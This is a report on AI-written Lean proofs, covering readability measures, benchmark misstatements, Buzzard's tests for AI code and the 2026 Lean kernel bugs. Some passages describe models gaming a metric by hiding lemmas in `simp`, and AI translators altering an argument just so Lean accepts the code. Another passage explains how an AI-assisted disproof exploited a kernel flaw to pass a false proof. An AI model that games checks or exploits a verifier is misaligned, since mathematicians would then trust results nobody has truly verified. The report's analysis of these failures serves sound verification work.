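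Ahuja and colleagues trained a small model separately for each measure. For every theorem, they give the model the original proof, the relevant lemmas, what remains to be proved after each step, and a summary in ordinary language. The model then generates several new versions of the proof, and training favors those that Lean accepts and that score better on the measure.

On Macbeth's measure, the share of theorems for which the model found an improvement rose from 3.7% to 10.6%. The share for which it produced a valid proof fell from 75% to 46%, because bolder rewrites fail more often. A failed rewrite wastes only computing time, since the user can keep the original. On average, the best version removed about one named lemma for every five theorems, roughly the same as GPT-5 without the extra information. GPT-5 did better when given that information. These tests mostly used research proofs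 by people, so they are weak evidence of how well the method would clean up AI proofs.

A model can also easily satisfy the measure in ways Macbeth might not like. It can lower the count by replacing three named lemmas with a call to `simp`, which may use just as many facts without naming them. That hides the argument from a reader who doesn't know what `simp` will try. Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and they did not ask library maintainers which proofs they preferred. Researchers can now reward AI systems for several properties that often accompany readable proofs, but nobody has shown that the resulting proofs are easier for people to understand.

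Users' comments on AI-written Lean code in late 2025 give her complaint some support. *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (Collins, Frieder and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18.5% of survey respondents had frustrations specific to formalization, such as code that did not match their intended style. More respondents complained about unreliability. The survey had only 31 usable responses, and AI has made much progress since then.

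AI systems can write clear proofs in ordinary prose. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reports how Ravi Vakil of Stanford University and his colleagues used systems built on Google's Gemini for a problem in algebraic geometry. Vakil called the proof of a simpler case "very elegant, correct, beautifully written". He said its clarity gave the team a new idea, which led them to the general result. The proof was not in Lean, so it doesn't contradict what Macbeth said about Lean proofs. Its clarity fits her third reason, since models have far more good mathematical prose to learn from than good Lean.

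### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

Macbeth illustrated her "coming dystopia" with a scenario that Alex Kontorovich, a number theorist at Rutgers University, had described at the National Academies workshop she helped plan in 2023. The scenario concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where the Riemann zeta function equals zero. The positions of the zeros control how regularly the prime numbers are spread out.

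Kontorovich (2023), in *Notes on a Path to AI Assistance in Mathematical Reasoning*, imagined two ways in which AI might prove it. In the "nightmare scenario", it produces a million lines that nobody understands, and people like him spend the rest of their lives trying to work out what the proof means. In the other, it produces a beautiful proof that everyone can follow. He wasn't sure that this was better, since he would then be out of business. Macbeth's slide includes only the nightmare scenario and omits Kontorovich's footnote, where he suggests that another AI system might digest the proof and explain it.

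The same notes include an example of a proof he considered readable, a Lean proof of a result in topology that he and Macbeth had written. He was pleased that nearly every line matched a line of the argument in ordinary language. Her later paper and talk present a different ideal, in which an algorithm can replace part of the prose argument.

Kontorovich called both outcomes "distant science fiction". On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the hypothesis. They released the proof in Lean, without a paper in ordinary language. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it fills 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, 17 times as long as the proof in Kontorovich's nightmare.

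Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge first said a written version of the proof would take more than 250,000 pages. He later admitted that he had inflated the length because he finds big numbers funny. The real figure was about 60,000 pages, and he expected most of the material to be unnecessary. The line count is therefore poor evidence of how concisely Claude can write, though 60,000 pages is still far more than anyone will read.

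Ten weeks earlier, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, had objected to AI companies' pursuit of famous problems. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and the other signatories accepted that AI could now solve major problems. But they argued that solving them is only a proxy for understanding, the real goal, and that using them as a benchmark harms mathematics. Macbeth had made a narrower point about the text of proofs and suggested ways to improve it. Both concerns apply to the Riemann proof, which settled the most famous question in the field before anyone could fully explain the answer.

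An ugly proof can still be the start of an explanation, because it gives mathematicians something definite to study. The outline of this one became clear quickly. An illustrated guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides it into fourteen components and three main stages:

1. Show that certain weighted sums over the prime numbers stay below a specific bound throughout arbitrarily late ranges.
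2. Show that a zero of the zeta function to the right of the line predicted by Riemann would contradict that bound.
3. Use the symmetry of the zeta function to rule out zeros on the left as well.

The second and third stages use well-understood methods. Almost all of the difficulty is in the first, which relies on extremely long chains of "theta lifts", operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another.

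Two days after the announcement, Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide in the style of traditional number theory. He used Claude and two other AI systems to help write it, much as Kontorovich's footnote had suggested. For the first stage, the draft reduces the bound to thirteen hypotheses stated in classical terms but does not prove any of them outright. By 25 November he was also checking a shortened version of the Lean proof.

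That did not settle whether the proof contains ideas that mathematicians can use elsewhere, which is a large part of why they wanted a proof. Williams (2026) wrote on 24 November, in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, that the proof's length, breadth and rough state made this impossible to judge. On 2 December, Holtz (2026) gave a much shorter derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, drawing on Rubinstein's guide and another mathematician's simplification. She restated the remaining arithmetic estimate more compactly but did not derive the bound it requires.

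## What a Lean check guarantees, and what AI provers owe to Lean and Mathlib

If Lean had checked a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians could accept it even if nobody could yet explain it. Relying on this check means assuming that the proof follows from the axioms, that the formal statement says what its author meant, and that no software bug or deceptive code has let a false proof through. Macbeth wrote about the first assumption in 2024, and her 2025 slides include an example of a faulty formal statement. She has no known public comment on bugs or deceptive code, which became a pressing subject only in 2026.

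### From the axioms to the theorem

Macbeth's 2024 paper defends abstraction by appealing to the reliability of Lean's check. When a prose proof applies an unfamiliar general lemma, the reader has to worry whether its conditions hold. The reader of a formal proof, Macbeth writes, "can trust you when you state that all the preconditions hold". In the Lax–Milgram proof, for example, Lean would reject the line that cites the general lemma if the writer had not established the lemma's conditions.

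Macbeth's reader still follows the argument and leaves only the conditions to the computer, whereas people may be tempted to leave everything to it when an AI writes the proof. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, says he believes results that Lean has verified. He calls this "basically an appeal to authority", since he doesn't know that they are true until he has studied them himself.

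People separated correctness from understanding before AI wrote proofs. In 2020 Peter Scholze challenged Lean users to formalize a theorem he had proved but still had small doubts about. De Moura (2026) writes in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* that a team led by Johan Commelin verified and simplified the proof "without fully understanding it".

Lean rests on type theory, while most mathematicians learn set theory. To reassure them, Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that translates standard set theory into a type theory like Lean's. The translation also works in reverse if set theory includes extra axioms for certain very large infinite sets, called inaccessible cardinals. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) give a more exact result for statements about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers, a class that includes the Riemann hypothesis.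 Lean can prove such a statement exactly when set theory with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals can. Anyone who accepts those cardinals therefore has no reason to distrust Lean's axioms on such questions.

### A misstated Olympiad problem

A valid proof is of little use if it proves the wrong theorem. Macbeth's example is problem 2 of the 1962 International Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for all real numbers x such that

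√(3 − x) − √(x + 1) > 1/2.

The answer is every x from −1 up to, but not including, 1 − √31/8, which is about 0.304.

Both roots exist when x lies between −1 and 3. Moving √(x + 1) to the right and squaring gives 3 − x > x + 1 + √(x + 1) + 1/4, or

√(x + 1) < 7/4 − 2x.

Macbeth calls this the "key intermediate observation". A square root is never negative, so x must be less than 7/8. Squaring again gives (x − 1)² > 31/64, so x is either below 1 − √31/8 or above 1 + √31/8, and the bound of 7/8 rules out the second range.

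This proves that every solution lies in the interval. A contestant must also show that every number in the interval is a solution, here by checking that the steps can be reversed. Scholes (1998) points out in *IMO 1962* that this converse needs care, because the condition on (x − 1)² alone also admits numbers that don't solve the problem.

Macbeth said that miniF2F misstates the problem, and the benchmark has two faults that would justify the complaint. One is that its prose and its Lean code don't match. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) prints both, and the prose has an extra square root over the whole left side that the formal statement lacks. With the extra root, the condition becomes √(3 − x) − √(x + 1) > 1/4 and the upper limit rises to 1 − √127/32, or about 0.648, so x = 1/2 solves the prose problem but not the formal one. The extra root may not have originated in miniF2F, since Art of Problem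 Solving's *1962 IMO Problems/Problem 2* also solves a version that has it.

The other fault is that the formal statement covers only one direction. It assumes the inequality and asks for a proof that x lies in the interval. That theorem would still be true if the interval ran from −1 to 1, so a prover could succeed with a wrong answer. Part of the conclusion, x ≥ −1, is also already an assumption. Macbeth labels the version she then proves "a variation" of the Olympiad problem.

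She also notes that the statement is in "easy mode", meaning that it gives the answer and asks for a proof. She uses the same label for two of her other examples, the AIME problems from 1990 and 1991. In the 1990 problem, the AI system only had to prove that x = 13, an answer that contestants had to find themselves.

Easy mode goes back to the start of the benchmark. *MiniF2F* (2021) illustrates its format with a multiple-choice question: if a and b are nonzero and ab = a − b, which of five numbers is a possible value of a/b + b/a − ab? In the formal version, the task is to prove that the value is 2. A contestant could find this by trying a = 1 and b = 1/2, but a prover has to show it for every permitted a and b. In this case, the prover's task is more demanding than the contestant's, even though the prover is given the answer.

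A miniF2F score counts proofs of the formal statements, so one-way statements and revealed answers make it a poor measure of how many contest problems a system could solve unaided. They matter less when comparing provers that attempt the same statements, but the statements vary between papers. *HunyuanProver* (2024) prints a proof of the 1962 problem with the extra root, while *Diffusion-Proof* (2026) uses the version without it.

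A faulty statement can also lower a score. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), which compares the benchmark with a corrected version, shows how AI systems translated a 1960 Olympiad problem about the inequality

4x² / (1 − √(2x + 1))² < 2x + 9.

The inequality holds from x = −1/2 up to 45/8, excluding 45/8 and 0, where the left side is undefined. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a theorem in which the inequality holds exactly on this range with 45/8 included. The two sides are equal at 45/8, so the theorem is false and no prover can prove it. Another translator, Kimina, also included 45/8, but its theorem was only that every solution lies in the range. That theorem is true but slightly weaker than it should be.

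Some reported defects are harmless. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) objects that the 1962 statement doesn't specify that the difference of the two roots is positive, but that follows from the assumption that the difference exceeds 1/2.

### Buzzard's tests for AI-generated code

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, each with the company as its author. It said its models had spent an average of three hours on each result. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code. Kevin Buzzard, Macbeth's colleague at Imperial, explained how to judge such code in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He was answering both people who think that Lean code makes a paper certainly correct and people who think that bugs in Lean make the check nearly worthless. His four questions, which Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* quotes in full, are in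 substance:

1. Does the Lean statement match the one in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

To show how a statement can go wrong, Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that says aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert would see the mistake at once.

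Research statements can be much harder to read. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needed over 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib lacked. The AI company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked them carefully. He considers the proof's existence by far the best evidence that the statement is right. It is good evidence that no definition leaves a group off the list, since the theorem would then be false, but weaker evidence that no definition lets in too much, because the theorem could then remain true while saying less, like the one-way Olympiad problem.

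In OpenAI's release, Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code, which is closer to 40% of the papers than 45%. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI said only that the code accompanied the papers.

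Compiling can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, in case it did something harmful such as deleting his files. His computer soon ran out of memory. He declined to comment on the result until Anthropic had lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the code compiled.

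A Lean file can compile without proving its theorem, because Lean lets users add axioms, and one of those axioms could be the theorem itself. A tool called Comparator guards against this. A person writes a trusted file that contains the statement and a gap where the proof should go, and Comparator checks that the submission proves that exact statement. An example on Reservoir, Lean's package index, allows only three axioms, all standard in Lean.

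Buzzard had no reason to expect OpenAI's code to fail any of these tests, but he complained that nobody had yet carried them out for many of the papers. Avigad and colleagues, including Buzzard, were harsher in October, writing that many of the prose and formal versions "diverge in subtle or significant ways".

Code that passes every test does not show that the accompanying prose proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) make this argument in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* about another OpenAI result, which shows that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time. They found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. An AI translator that only has to produce code Lean accepts can change the argument.

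That does not cast doubt on the theorem itself. Avigad and colleagues had little doubt that the solution is correct, though they found the written proof mostly incomprehensible. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. Their result rules out a method that resolves every possible ambiguity in mathematical prose, but it doesn't measure how often translations of real papers go wrong.

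### The kernel bugs of July 2026

Buzzard's last question had become urgent that summer, after Patrick Hulin, with help from OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, found a bug that could make Lean's kernel accept a false proof. Lean 4.32.1 fixed the bug on 22 July. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), the bug did not affect checks with Comparator.

Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Both Lean and nanoda, an independently written checker, accepted the disproof.

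De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the exploit relied on the kernel's handling of nested inductive types. An inductive type specifies a kind of data by listing the ways to build it. It is nested if its definition places the type inside another one, as when a tree consists of a label and a list of smaller trees. The kernel converts such a definition into a simpler auxiliary type. If the outer type had a parameter that its contents never used, the conversion dropped that parameter and the kernel did not check it. An attacker could supply a meaningless expression for the parameter and use it to prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows.

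A proof written in the usual way could not trigger the bug, because another part of Lean would catch the bad expression first. The code had to send the definition straight to the kernel. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later and released it the same day. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that this time Comparator offered no protection.

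nanoda did not have the same bug. Kumar had used a week-old copy with an unrelated flaw, which its developers had just fixed, and the disproof exploited both. He thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's flaw.

Lawrence Paulson, a developer of the rival proof assistant Isabelle, concluded in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that second checkers bring little benefit for the effort they take. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compared them to a spare car that you tow everywhere, only for it to break down too. He favors an older design that stores no complete record of each proof and lets only a small protected part of the program create theorems.

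De Moura, who designed Lean, replied in effect that fooling both checkers had taken two separate bugs. He also reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught every one. The developers have fixed those mistakes, and the online version of Comparator now runs nanoda by default. This weakens Paulson's argument, though a second checker helps only people who keep it up to date.

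### The human work behind AI provers

AI provers depend on Lean for training as well as for checking. *Ethical guidelines for AI use in mathematical research* describes AlphaProof as a hybrid of Google's Gemini language model and Lean, in which the model generates possible solutions and Lean tests them. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof by reinforcement learning, using Lean to grade its attempts, so mathematicians did not have to read each one.

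The form of the problem also matters. For the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof received each problem as a single theorem, with any special definitions rewritten as assumptions. Reservoir's *IMO Lean formalization conventions* recommends separate definitions instead, because a prover probably must handle them to be useful in practice.

A proof of the 1962 problem by the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 shows how much provers rely on Mathlib. *MPS-Prover* (2025) prints the proof, which uses Mathlib's square root function, its lemma that square roots are never negative, and the tactics `linarith` and `positivity`. Macbeth co-wrote `positivity`, which the proof uses in one place to confirm that √31 is not negative. The proof also derives 7 − 8x > 4√(x + 1), which is her key observation multiplied by 4. Nothing marks this step as the important one among the many other labelled steps, several of which only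 repeat earlier ones.

Mathlib has grown quickly since the joint article of 2024. The later figures in the table come from de Moura and Hales.

| | November 2024 | May 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorems | over 160,000 | over 270,000 | nearly 300,000 |
| Definitions | over 80,000 | not given | over 100,000 |
| Lines of code | about 1.5 million | over 2.2 million | 2.5 million |
| Contributors | over 300 | over 750 | over 700 |

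The two contributor counts for 2026 differ slightly, but both are more than double the 2024 figure. The number of theorems has nearly doubled, while the number of definitions has risen by only about a quarter.

Formal definitions need ongoing maintenance. In the joint article, Avigad and colleagues trace Mathlib's definition of linear independence from Johannes Hölzl's first version in 2017. Alexander Bentkamp reformulated it in 2019, Anne Baanen moved it and its supporting theorems into their own file in 2020, and Miyahara Kō ported that file to Lean 4 in 2023. An AI system that uses the definition today benefits from this work.

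De Moura's slides on Mathlib quote Macbeth, without a date or source, as saying that she is "investing time now" so that "somebody in the future can have that amazing experience". The remark is about future users of the library and doesn't mention AI.

AI has sharply reduced the work of writing formal proofs. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on packing spheres in three dimensions, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In March 2026 the company Math, Inc. announced an AI-written proof of the 24-dimensional version with about as many lines, roughly a week after announcing the 8-dimensional case.

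Provers may also come to depend less on Mathlib. Axiom's statement of the classification is part of Tau Ceti, a library of AI-written Lean code that includes many definitions Mathlib doesn't have. In January 2026 Josef Urban reported that AI had written 130,000 lines of formal topology in two weeks, using a set-theoretic proof assistant instead of Lean. He expected automatic formalization to become commonplace "regardless of which proof assistant is used".

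Many AI-written proofs are never checked with a proof assistant. More than half of the papers in OpenAI's release had no Lean code, and three of those have already been retracted because of a sign error.
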